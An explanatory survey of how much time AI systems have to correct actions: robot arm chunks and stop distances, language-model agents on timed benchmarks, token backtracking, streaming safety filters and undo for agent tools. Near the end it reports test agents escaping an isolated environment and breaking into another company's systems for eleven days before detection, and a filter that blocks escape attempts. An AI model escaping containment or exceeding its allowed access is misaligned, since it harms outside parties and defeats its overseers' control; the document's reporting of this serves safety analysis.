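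*X-World* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with a fixed prefix. Its arms take 30 commands a second, and the prefix has six movements, which last 200 ms. A new chunk usually takes 91 ms from picture to delivery, so a computation can take about twice as long as usual before the arms run out of movements. A prefix of two movements would last only 67 ms, less than one ordinary computation. In tests, the success rate was 65% with two movements, 70% with four, 80% with six and 75% with eight, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts. The 91 ms is not an upper limit, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the slowest computations or how often the queue runs empty.

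### What can stop the arm

All of these methods except pausing treat the old chunk as a useful guide to the new one, but the old chunk becomes a bad guide if an obstacle suddenly appears. Cai and colleagues note that the frozen prefix is then harmful and that none of the methods they compared can handle abrupt changes. Even a perfect new chunk would come too late to change the movements already committed, so something that doesn't depend on the model has to stop the arm.

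In a protective stop on an industrial robot, a separate safety controller halts the arm when a laser scanner or light curtain detects a person too close, or when the arm exceeds a limit on speed, force or position. Work can resume once the cause is gone. In Black and colleagues' experiments, the arms' own swinging triggered a protective stop with nobody in the way. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, and Gu and colleagues consider one necessary for experiments with real robots, along with supervision and a safeguarded workspace.

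The stop has to begin while there is still enough distance left. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that work near people, gives the minimum distance between a person and a moving robot as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves towards the robot before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
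- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

In 2025 ISO revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and added the content of ISO/TS 15066 to Part 2, which covers complete installations. The permitted approaches include keeping a distance between the robot and people, and allowing contact but limiting its force and pressure. If a system that keeps a distance doesn't measure the person's speed, it normally has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

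Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s. The sensor and safety controller take 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. In those 0.4 s, the person, moving at 1.6 m/s, covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.20 m for C, Z_d and Z_r together, the minimum distance is 1.09 m. At half the speed and with equally strong braking, the arm stops in 0.15 s and the minimum distance falls to 0.69 m. An arm that slows down as people approach can therefore keep working much closer to them.

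S_p is a conservative estimate of the point of no return, expressed as a distance instead of a time. It doesn't include s or d because the safety controller doesn't wait for the model, so a faster model doesn't allow people to stand any closer.

A shorter wait can, however, make stops rarer. To avoid a stop, the model has to change the arm's course before the person comes within 1.09 m. In the example, the person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the camera has to detect the person at least 2.7 m away if the longest wait is 620 ms, or 1.7 m away if it is 240 ms. Camera delay and the time the arm needs to turn aside increase both distances. If the person steps out from behind a shelf at 1.5 m, the arm may well have to stop in either case.

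A protective stop can interrupt a robot in the middle of a task. A robot pouring tea may spill it, and one holding a half-folded shirt may lose its grip. The movements still in the queue also no longer fit the situation, so the software has to discard them and start from a new image before the arm moves again.

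## Language models working against a physical deadline

The robot arms described so far run on models trained to output movements, which usually takes them a few tenths of a second or less. General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, can also control an arm. They take in camera images and an instruction, then choose the arm's next position or write a short program that moves it. One such decision often takes more than ten seconds. That delay does no harm when the arm is stacking plates, but it can be too long when the arm has to take milk off a hot hob before it boils over.

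An action window is the time in which an act can still achieve its goal. For the milk, it is the time in which switching off the hob still works. A process in the world sets this window, whether or not any system has made a decision. An intervention window begins with a system's own decision. In this example, it is the time in which the robot can still reverse a decision to leave the hob on.

### Eighteen tasks with a closing time

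*Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (Zhan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents AWAIT, a benchmark of 18 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms. Each task has a condition that opens the action window and a condition that closes it. The simulator finds the closing time by projecting how the process would continue after the window opens if the robot did nothing more. In a task with a pan of milk, the window opens when the milk reaches 60°C and closes when it would reach 98°C or overflow, whichever comes first. The milk warms by 2.4°C a second and expands, and by the benchmark's formulas it reaches the rim at about 96°C, roughly 15.2 s after the window opens.

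The robot succeeds only if it achieves the goal inside the window. Sending the right command in time isn't enough. The tasks fall into three types, with six tasks each:

| Window type | What opens it | Examples | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-triggered | An act by the robot | Requesting a code that expires, inking a stamp | 21.8 s |
| Cued | A process that the robot can watch beforehand | Heating milk, inflating a balloon | 18.1 s |
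| Sudden-onset | An event without reliable warning | Catching a falling ruler, stopping a row of dominoes | 2.2 s |

The means hide a wide spread, from 0.25 s for the ruler to 36.7 s for picking a block off a conveyor belt.

In AWAIT, when the agent (the model together with its tools) reaches a decision, the simulator advances by the computing time the decision took before the new command takes effect. During that time, the milk keeps heating and the arms keep moving towards their previous targets. Zhan and colleagues can also divide this delay by 10 or 100 to imitate faster computing, while the arms move at their normal speed. The delay excludes the wait between sending a request to a remote model and the start of its reply, so a real robot would be slower still.

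### Zero in real time

Zhan and colleagues tested four ways of organising an agent, each with two models. In real time, all eight combinations scored 0% on every type of window. Five people who operated the simulated arms remotely, by moving a pair of real ones, scored 85.4%. The best agent reached 36.1% with computing sped up 10 times and 50.8% with computing sped up 100 times. In both cases it was PyRUA-Lean, which writes short programs, running on GPT-6 Astra. With a single model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the four methods compare as follows:

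| Method | Mean time per decision | Score in real time | Computing 10 times faster | Computing 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native agent (sets arm targets directly) | 12.0 s | 0% | 23.3% | 46.1% |
| PyRUA-Lean | 26.9 s | 0% | 26.1% | 41.7% |
| Q0-Preview | 70.2 s | 0% | 13.1% | 44.9% |
| CaP-X | 130.8 s | 0% | 0% | 10.2% |

The arm can partly succeed and still score zero, because most tasks give no credit for partial completion. In some runs, it completed the first step correctly but ran out of time for the rest.

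Slow computing doesn't explain all the failures either. In a second set of tests, Zhan and colleagues gave every decision the same fixed delay. With delays below 6% of the window, the best agent scored only 62.7%. With delays of 20% or more, scores ranged from 1.9% to 21.5%.

Benchmarks that pause the world while the model computes miss this problem. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) cites the RT-Safe benchmark, in which agents completed about as many tasks with the world paused (91.3%) as with it running (94.1%). But with the world running, collisions rose 12.3-fold, and the share of runs that succeeded without a safety event fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

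### Several decisions, one window

A 12-second decision fits easily into a 30-second window, yet the native agent failed in such windows too. If a task needs n decisions of d seconds each after the window opens, plus m seconds of movement, it can succeed only if

nd + m ≤ W

where W is the length of the window. In one task the robot presses a button, reads a three-digit code from a display and has 30 s to enter it. The native agent sets one target per arm and decision, so pressing three keys one after another takes at least three decisions, or 36 s.

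PyRUA-Lean needs fewer decisions because a single program can contain many movements. In one run with computing sped up 10 times, it took 4.1 s to decide on a program that moved the arm through 33 targets in 1.4 s and entered the whole code. At normal speed, that one decision would have taken about 41 s, longer than the entire window.

In one run of the milk task, each decision took 5 s and the agent received the remaining time along with each picture. When it saw the milk at about 79°C, 7.1 s remained. With so little time left, it chose to switch off the hob at once and move the arm faster than before, and 2.1 s remained after that decision. The heat also had to be off for a full second, so the arm had about 1.1 s to reach the switch, which it did.

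If the agent had decided to look again first, it would have needed two decisions, taking 10 s in total, and the milk would have boiled over almost 3 s before the arm could move. No later decision could have come in time to correct the choice to wait, even though that choice would have looked harmless and provisional.

### Knowing the time left

Zhan and colleagues told the native agent with GPT-6.1 Sol throughout which windows had opened and how long each would remain open. Its score rose from 50.3% to 58.1% when delays were below 6% of the window, and from 40.8% to 46.6% when they were between 6 and 20%. With longer delays it rose only from 10.8% to 12.2%, and not at all for sudden-onset windows.

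The timing information helped the agent stop preparing and act. In one run it learned that touching the ink pad had already started the stamp's 15-second countdown, so it decided not to dip the stamp again and stamped the paper in time. But the agent received this information only when it asked for a new picture. In a test in which moles popped up for 2.35 s at a time, CaP-X missed four of the six windows because they opened and closed between two pictures, although each decision took only 0.6 s. The information also came directly from the simulator, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to estimate the time left from the foam, and a wrong estimate could make it wait when it should act.

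Faster computing sometimes made the arm act later. In one pair of runs on the conveyor task, the faster agent saved 3.2 s of computing before it first closed the gripper. But it spent an extra 4.4 s taking more pictures and repositioning the arm, so it closed the gripper 1.2 s later than the slower agent. When Zhan and colleagues raised the speed-up from 10 to 100, the native agent's average score doubled, but it did worse in 16.7% of the scenes. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because a language model rarely behaves the same way twice.

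### The same problem on a screen

Software makes the effect of delay easier to isolate, because researchers can run the same task live, slowed down or paused. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small games in which an agent sees screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard. In one, the agent has to type a code on a keyboard whose keys drift. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each decision. More reasoning effort raised its score from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't require quick reactions, but only from 8% to 9% on the live ones.

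Delay can reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 s per response, with Jev, which picks from a list of permitted moves in about 0.5 s. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused while the models responded, but when the games kept running, it scored 1.5 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.5. Speed alone isn't enough, since several other models were as fast as Jev but scored below 5.

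Pan and colleagues also separate response latency, the time from the observation to the model's reply, from the age of the action, the time from the observation until the action takes effect. A reply may have to wait for the game's next step, so the age of the action can exceed the response latency. In a game of Snake, the model chose to turn left, which was safe on the screen it had seen. The reply took 824 ms, but the snake moved every 667 ms, so the snake had moved down before the turn took effect, and the turn killed it.

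### Right when sent, wrong on arrival

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, break the delay down further by recording when the screen changes, when the agent receives a picture of it, when the agent commits to an action and when the application receives that action. In their example, two clicks on a disappearing notification each arrived 400 ms after the picture they were based on, and both missed. In one run, the notification vanished after the agent had committed, while the click was on its way. In the other, it had vanished before the agent committed, but the newest picture available still showed it. The first agent needed faster delivery and the second needed newer pictures, a difference that can't be seen from the 400 ms total alone.

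To isolate the effect of delivery delay, Chen and Wang use a simulated trading screen on which a buy signal can change to a sell signal. A scripted controller commits the same order at the same moment, the signal reverses at the same moment, and only the delivery delay changes, between 0 and 40 ms. If the signal reverses 20 ms after the commitment, the same order is correct if it takes 10 ms to arrive but wrong if it takes 30 ms. To prevent this error, the order has to arrive sooner, the agent has to predict the reversal, or the receiving program has to check that the signal still holds, because better reasoning about the old screen can't prevent it.

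Before the commit point, a correction can be very cheap. Chen and Wang's controller keeps taking pictures while the model computes, and just before it commits a click, it moves the click to the target's latest position. This takes about 1 ms. The obvious alternative is to start the model again with a new picture, which adds up to 6.1 s. They compared both with leaving the click alone, using a balloon that the agent had to click (successes in 100 trials):

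| Movement of the balloon | Leave the click alone | Start the model again | Move the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| One jump of 96 pixels, then still | 0 | 99 | 100 |

When the balloon moved at 2 pixels a second, the agent always hit it if it clicked without reconsidering, and always missed if it reconsidered first. Reconsidering worked only when the balloon came to rest or hardly moved. Moving the click to follow the balloon keeps the intervention window open until the last moment, but it requires task-specific code and assumes that clicking the balloon is still the right action. If a buy signal becomes a sell signal, for example, the agent has to make a new decision, with the full delay. Once the application has received the click, whether anyone can undo it depends on the software, as the next section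 discusses.

### Half a second against real deadlines

Smaller models can react much faster than the agents in AWAIT. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, measured a model that watches a screen and presses the key named in a short-lived prompt. Its median reaction time was 567 ms with three possible keys and 730 ms with five. They compared these times with 19 documented deadlines from real products and rules, among them:

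| Deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Blocking a blow in the fighting game Street Fighter III | 83 to 167 ms |
| Pressing a key to enter the settings of a fast-starting PC | up to about 200 ms |
| Double-click in Windows | 500 ms |
| Short pop-up message on Android | 2 s |
| Choosing an operating system in the GRUB start menu | 5 s |
| Taking over from an automated lane-keeping system | 10 s |
| One-time login code | 30 s |

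Five of the 19 are shorter than 567 ms and the other 14 are at least 2 s, so the fast model has enough time for most of them if each needs only one action. Three of the five short ones (double-tap, double-click and long press) limit the spacing or length of the user's own presses, not the time to react to an event. An agent could send both clicks with a single command.

Pan and colleagues measured 19 s per response for GPT-6.1-sol, a large model. An agent that slow would miss the pop-up, the start menu and the lane-keeping system's request, and would barely have time to use a fresh login code.

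### Deciding before the event

To save time, Dong and colleagues have the model decide while nothing is happening. It writes a short list of possible events, each with a response and a deadline, such as pressing Enter if the prompt asks for Enter. When the screen changes, the same model only has to name the matching entry, which takes about 0.3 s, and the software carries out the stored response. With prompts that stayed on screen for 650 ms, this raised the success rate from 50% to 79%. Two other ways of acting early never succeeded at the windows tested: sending keys without looking at the prompt, and predicting two steps ahead before replanning.

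The agent must also finish preparing in time. Writing the list took about 1.8 s, and Dong and colleagues calculated that the agent needs 2.4 s of quiet to be sure of finishing. With 0.5 or 1 s of quiet, it failed all 42 trials; with 2 s, it did about as well as the ordinary agent; and with 4 s, it succeeded every time. The model that picks the entry must be fast too. One model that took about 2.5 s to pick an entry never succeeded with the list, but succeeded in about half the trials without it.

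The list needs one entry for each event that can happen. With five possible prompts and room for five entries, the agent pressed no wrong keys. With room for only one or two, it wrote vague entries that matched any prompt, and with room for seven, it filled the spare places with catch-all responses. It pressed a wrong key in 12 to 15 of 42 trials at each of these three list sizes. Preparing responses can therefore lead an agent to give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have given a late one, and the wrong answer may do more harm.

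On 39 timed tasks from another benchmark, the prepared agent solved six and the ordinary agent seven, but mostly different ones. Four tasks were solved only by the prepared agent, which could list the possible responses beforehand. The ordinary agent alone solved five that required several steps or depended on a value or position that appeared late, which an agent misses if it decides early.

### Programs that keep looking

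A program can adapt to changes better than a list of responses chosen in advance, because it applies its fixed rule to the newest image. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write code during their games, its live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. On the drifting keyboard, its script compared images to find the keys and clicked them within 200 ms, while the model was still working on its next response.

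*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) moves all the model's work to the time between attempts. The model writes a program to play a game, watches a recording of it playing for a minute, and revises it, with up to eight attempts. A program for the number puzzle 2048 took a median of 5.5 ms to read the board and choose a move. Across 170 game tasks, the programs made 47.8% progress on average, compared with 30.9% for a small model that chose the moves itself.

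That small model executed queued moves while it computed, much as a robot arm executes action chunks, so it also responds late to a surprise. At the 3 s delay that Qiu and colleagues aimed for, the first response comes 3 to 6 s after the surprise becomes visible. That is far too slow for their example, in which a collision is one second away and avoiding it takes 0.3 s, so the correction has to begin within 0.7 s. A program that finishes within one 200 ms step of the game can respond in 0.2 to 0.4 s.

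The size of the programs' lead is less certain. A larger model wrote the programs, and each run's score was the best of up to eight attempts, while the small model played once for three minutes. When the same large model both wrote programs and played directly on 31 tasks, the programs made 32.3% progress and direct play made 26.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The method also depends on repeated attempts. Crashing in a game does no damage, but a car or a walking robot would have to make its failed attempts in simulation.

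Pan and colleagues instead use the slow model as a teacher. Between attempts, GPT-6.1-sol studied the failures of the fast model, Jev, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions, which Jev then followed without further help. Like a program, the instructions let Jev choose each move after seeing the current state. Two rounds raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2 out of 100, still far from mastering the games.

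A plan made in advance, like an airline crew's V1, is only as good as the data behind it. Preparation works best when the possible events are few and known, and when fast code can read the last detail, such as the position of a key or the height of foam. For example, a robot heating milk could run a small program that switches off the hob when foam lifts the surface, so the language model would have no decision to make inside the window.

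If something happens that the program doesn't cover, such as a cloth catching fire beside the pan, the language model has to decide what to do, and the robot needs a safe default action for the seconds this takes. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, researchers rarely specify whether the robot should hold its pose, continue its last command or retreat. Holding still would let the milk boil over. Switching off the hob is a better default, because the robot can reheat the milk later.

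## Text generation: when a word or command becomes final

Most of the text that language models write, such as answers to questions, letters and commands for other programs, has no physical deadline. The time available to correct a word therefore depends on how the model generates text and on who or what receives it.

Most language models write one token at a time. From the prompt and everything it has written so far, the model calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply t₁ to tₙ to a prompt P is therefore a product in which each factor depends on all the earlier choices:

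p(t₁ … tₙ | P) = p(t₁ | P) × p(t₂ | P, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | P, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

At 100 tokens a second, a round figure for the calculations below, each choice takes 10 ms.

No momentum carries an unfinished draft forward. If the software pauses after any token, the text stays in memory and the model can continue an hour later as if nothing had happened. The pause costs waiting time and a little storage. Correcting the text can cost much more, depending on how far the text has got. There are four candidates for the commit point:

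| Candidate commit point | Cost of a correction from then on |
|---|---|
| The software picks the token | One token of computing, about 10 ms, if the correction comes at once |
| Later tokens build on it | All the text that depends on it |
| A reader sees or hears it | A visible correction, and the reader can't unread the original |
| A program acts on it | Anything from a trivial undo to a permanent loss |

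In an ordinary model, picking a token counts as a commit point because the normal loop only adds text. If the model writes the wrong year, it can add "correction: 1923", but the error stays. To remove it, developers have to change the software around the model or train the model differently.

### Throwing away a bad start

Suppose a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, then uses that year to calculate the bridge's age and names the wrong prime minister as guest of honour. Replacing only the year would leave the other two errors in place. To correct all three, the system must delete everything from the year onwards and generate it again. At 100 tokens a second, correcting an error caught at the end of a 25-token sentence discards at most 0.25 s of output. If the error is caught after 1,000 tokens, the correction discards 10 s of output, and regenerating the text takes about another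 10 s.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) taught models to make such deletions themselves. When the model has begun an unsafe reply, it produces a special reset token and starts again, at most once per reply. The software removes the abandoned start from the final text, but the model can still draw on it to write a safer version. In 2023, Cundy and Ermon had tried a backspace token that removes only the token before it.

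*Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full reset is wasteful when only one phrase is at fault after pages of good text. Its method lets the model go back to any point and continue from there. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then gives the number of tokens to remove.

A model might generate a faulty 15-token phrase after 1,500 correct tokens. If it detects the fault at the end of the phrase, a reset discards 15 s of work and backing up discards 0.15 s. If it detects the fault 200 tokens later, backing up discards 2.15 s, an eighth of what a reset would then discard.

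Training a model to delete its own text can make it worse at other things. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports that a model trained on data made by the 2025 recipe did much worse than a standard model on the LMSYS benchmark, with Gemini 2.0 as the judge. That paper proposes a competing method, so the result needs an independent check. These methods also work only if the model detects its own mistake, and they can't take back words that a reader has already seen.

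### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models don't have to write from left to right. A masked diffusion model, as *NAVIRA* (2026) describes it, starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for each, fills in some of them and repeats until no blanks remain.

Most diffusion models never change a token once they have placed it, according to *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), although in principle they could revise any word until the end. Yao (2026) explains in *Remask, Don't Replace* that a model filling several blanks in one step also chooses each token without regard to the others. If New York and Los Angeles are both likely, two neighbouring blanks may become "New" and "Angeles", and later predictions build on that pair if it stays.

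*Don't Settle Too Early* trains a model to find its wrong tokens, erase them and fill the blanks again. Yao's method does the same without extra training. It checks the probability the model now assigns to each token it has placed, erases the improbable ones and leaves the blanks for later steps to fill. With the same method of finding suspicious tokens, erasing them gave better results than replacing them immediately, probably because a token stops influencing its neighbours once it is erased.

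*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) argues that erasing tokens before replacing them may make correction less efficient, and trains its model to swap tokens directly. Yao's results concern text quality, so they don't answer this objection about speed. Still, erasing seems to add little computation. If a model fills 256 blanks in 64 steps, one extra step to refill a few of them adds less than 2% to the work. An ordinary model returning to the middle of a finished 256-token text would have to discard half of it. The advantage shrinks if correcting one token makes many others wrong.

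### Filters that read along

Companies that offer chatbots often add a filter, a separate model that checks replies for harmful content. Many filters need the complete reply. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting problem. If the service shows the text immediately, the user has read a harmful reply before the service can withdraw it. If the service waits for the filter, users wait for harmless replies too. An 800-token reply would appear after 8 s at the earliest.

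Li and colleagues built a filter that scores each token as it arrives and stops the reply after k harmful ones. They trained it on 29,000 prompts and replies. A language model had marked the harmful sentences, and a program labelled the nouns, verbs and other content words in them as harmful. The filter also learned to predict whether the complete reply would be harmful, which helps it judge an unfinished one.

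It did about as well as filters that process the whole reply, although it processed only 18% of a reply on average. It stopped about half of the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

The special training greatly reduced the number of harmless replies stopped by mistake. When Li and colleagues applied a 7-billion-parameter filter trained on complete replies to unfinished ones, it wrongly stopped 37% of the harmless replies. Their own filter of the same size wrongly stopped 2.3%. Both caught at least 97% of the harmful ones.

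For a busy service, a rate of 2.3% means many false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would stop about 23 harmless replies for each harmful one it caught. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, since more than a third of the harmless replies in the data answered harmful prompts, which probably makes them harder to judge. A service can also reduce false alarms by raising k. In the tests, this increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues would choose a low k for children and a higher one for customer service.

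Stopping early still leaves some harmful text on the screen. The harmful replies in the data average about 416 words, so a user who sees the text as it is generated will have seen about 75 words before the filter stops the reply.

*SentGuard* (2026) checks text sentence by sentence, mostly while the model writes the next part, so the checking adds little delay. It stopped unsafe replies an average of 64 to 451 tokens before they would have ended, depending on the benchmark. At 100 tokens a second, that is 0.6 to 4.5 s.

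### Holding text back

A service can keep those first harmful words off the screen by holding back the newest part of the text. If the model writes 100 tokens a second and the service holds back the newest 50, each token reaches the reader 0.5 s after the model wrote it. The reader notices the delay only at the start, because the text then appears at its normal speed.

The buffer has to cover the time the filter needs. Let b be the number of tokens held back, r the tokens written per second, m the number of further tokens the filter has to see before it can recognise a harmful passage, and f its computing time. The time to spare before the first harmful token appears is

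W = (b − m)/r − f

The formula used for the car and the crate also applies here, with tokens in place of metres. In Li and colleagues' data, roughly seven in ten words of a harmful sentence are labelled harmful. A filter that waits for ten such words and recognises them all therefore needs about 15 words, or some 20 tokens. If it takes 0.1 s to compute (an assumed figure), a 50-token buffer leaves 0.2 s to spare. A filter that needed 50 tokens would finish 0.1 s too late.

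A faster model shortens the reader's wait but leaves the filter a smaller margin. At 200 tokens a second, the same buffer lasts 0.25 s, and the margin is only 0.05 s.

None of this gives a person time to step in. A moderator who reads four words a second needs 12.5 s for 50 words, so a service with human review of every passage would have to hold the text for longer than that. A short buffer also fails against instructions that are dangerous only as a whole, because the reader has most of the text before a filter can recognise the danger.

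### Interrupting a spoken reply

A voice assistant inevitably has a buffer of unspoken words, because a model can write much faster than anyone talks. At 2.5 words a second, 50 words take 20 s to speak, but a model writing 100 tokens a second has them ready in less than a second. If the user interrupts after 8 s, the assistant can drop the remaining 30 words. Stopping mid-sentence only makes it sound abrupt, whereas a robot arm has to carry out its committed prefix.

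*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) measures stop latency, the time from an interruption until the assistant falls silent, and response latency, the time from the interruption until its next reply begins. The assistant has to stop for a real interruption but keep talking when the listener only says "uh-huh".

Most systems that listen while they speak detect interruptions by checking for a voice, according to *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). This is quick, but a murmur can be mistaken for an interruption. Some models that handle the whole conversation themselves are less likely to make this mistake, but they don't stop promptly when the user clearly wants to speak.

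*HiThink Turn* (2026) shows how much time an early decision saves. Its model processes sound in 240 ms pieces, and the complete system took 0.625 s on average to respond. In a test with interruptions, the researchers compared two rules for acting on the same predictions. Under the first, the system acted only when the model predicted that it was time to respond. Under the second, it also acted when the model predicted an interruption, which the model can do before the user finishes the sentence. The second rule raised the success rate from 89% to 98% and cut the average decision time in successful cases from 3.38 to 1.32 s. With this rule, an assistant that keeps talking until it decides would speak about five fewer words over the user.

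After an interruption, the model's record of the conversation has to match what the user heard. If the model generated 50 words but the assistant spoke only 20, keeping all 50 in the record might lead the model to refer later to something the user never heard. *TASTE2* (2026) cuts the record exactly where the speech stopped. Even with an accurate record, the next reply may ignore what the user said. *EchoChain* (2026) tests for this because earlier benchmarks focused on timing and on whether the assistant noticed the interruption.

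### When the text is a command

A software agent also acts by writing text. The model writes a command that names a tool and gives the details, such as the recipient and wording of an email, and a program carries it out. Until the program receives the command, it can be revised like any other draft.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes software that enforces rules about the order of actions at this stage. A shop might require, for example, that its agent verify a customer's identity before opening the account. The software checks the command as the model writes it. If part of the command breaks a rule, the software discards only the tokens after the last acceptable part, so the model doesn't have to rewrite the whole command.

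Once a program has acted, the cost of a correction depends on the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, separate an agent's context, which the software can always cut back, from the changes the agent has made in the world. They sort actions into four classes:

| Class | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (here: changes nothing) | Reading a file | None needed |
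| Reversible | Creating a file | Delete the file |
| Compensable | Sending an email, booking a ticket | Send a correction, cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | None, or only at a prohibitive cost |

They prove from these definitions that no planning method can avoid the cost of correcting a compensable action or fully satisfy a new instruction that conflicts with an irreversible one. The proof takes only a few lines because the definitions already contain most of the result. In practice, a more capable model would face the same limits, such as being unable to unsend an email.

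Zhai and colleagues also propose a way to handle changes a user makes to the instructions halfway through a task. The software looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It keeps everything before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can from there on, and has the model make a new plan.

They tested this with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. Each change of instructions contradicted something the agent had already done and could only compensate for:

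| Response to the new instructions | Quality (1 to 5) | Finished steps discarded | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (agent had them from the start) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Go back to the conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Start the task again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Add them and carry on | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Going back to the conflict produced about the same quality as starting again and discarded far less finished work, but it used 17% more tokens, including those spent checking for conflicts and judging the results. Both methods produced much worse results than an agent that had the right instructions from the start. The real loss from a late correction is probably larger, because the tools were simulated and no real guests could act on the first invitation, for example by buying a train ticket.

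### Approval, delay and undo

Three common ways to keep a command correctable for longer are to require a person's approval, delay the command, and prepare a way to undo it.

Approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on five levels of reversibility and used the ratings to decide when an agent should pause. They applied this to 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 in which they could trace an attack to a particular action. Their software would have held that action for approval in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data would have held it in 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, their software added nine requests for approval, or about one in every 134 runs.

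Those are good numbers, though 29 successes out of 29 are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 10%, at 95% confidence. The researchers' ratings are less certain. For about a quarter of the tools they could compare, the tool's description implied a different level from theirs. Of 148 ratings approved by a reviewer who worked with AI assistance, only 75 matched the researchers' own. If careful raters disagree this often, a company can't assume its agent will pause at every command the company would regret.

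A delay doesn't require anyone to approve anything. Mail programs that offer to "undo" a sent message usually wait some seconds before they send it. If the program waits 30 s, the sender has 30 s to notice a mistake and click "undo", and after that can only send a correction. Senders catch more mistakes when the delay is longer, but as with the order on the trading screen, a decision may be out of date by the time it arrives.

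*POLAR* (2026) traces current undo systems for agents back to the "saga" of 1987, a long database transaction made up of steps, each with a matching step that compensates for it. SagaLLM (2025) has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the work, and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent reverts them if they have made matters worse.

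Few agents that run for long periods can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, calls rollback the rarest capability, and the ability to reverse effects outside the system, such as a payment, is rarer still. The software also has to record, as it acts, which information led to which action. Otherwise, if an agent turns out to have relied on false data, nobody can tell which of its actions to reverse.

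Undoing an action gets harder with time, even when the software has prepared for it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on what the software had saved beforehand and what had changed since. For instance, restoring yesterday's copy of a shared document also removes what a colleague added this morning. Later tokens make a draft harder to revise in the same way.

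### Eleven days before anyone noticed

Approval, delay and undo all depend on a person or system recognising the mistake. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the activity began on 8 July and the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began to contain it the next day.

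Detection took eleven days, nearly two million times as long as a half-second buffer. Even if every command had been delayed by a day, the first ones would have run ten days before anyone noticed. OpenAI took its first steps to contain the agents at least a week after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

On 27 June, an alert had led OpenAI's staff to related activity in an earlier test, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. People had data and judged it harmless, so part of the delay was decision time, in the terms used for the car, and a better sensor would not have been enough. OpenAI also writes that its product safeguards would have classed the activity as unsafe, but it had left them out of these tests to measure what the models could do.

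An automatic block stops a command without waiting for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that does this in the company's own tests. If the filter detects that a model is trying to escape from its test environment, it blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. A slow reply from that person does no harm, at least for behaviour that the filter recognises.

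### Does text have a window?

Software can safely pause text generation and delete any part of the draft, which supports a wide intervention window. Zhai and colleagues take this view of an agent's context, which they say never limits how well the agent can adapt. But they exclude the computing and time already used, because nobody can recover them. The working definition of structural cost includes discarding finished work, so correcting a wrong assumption on the first page of a long report has a high structural cost even if nobody has read any of it.

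The window for correcting text depends on how much discarded work is acceptable, and somebody has to set that limit, as with braking a car. At 10 ms per token, a limit of half a second gives a window of 50 tokens, and a limit of ten seconds gives 1,000. Taken too literally, the same definition gives text no window at all. The next token builds on the last one after 10 ms, and in a chat without a buffer the reader sees it almost as quickly, so every later correction either discards work or comes too late for the reader. But if the 10 ms of computing wasted by deleting one extra token is a structural cost, so is the fuel a car uses to regain speed after gentle braking. The argument that there is no window is much stronger for a settled payment or a secret spoken aloud, where no such limit helps.

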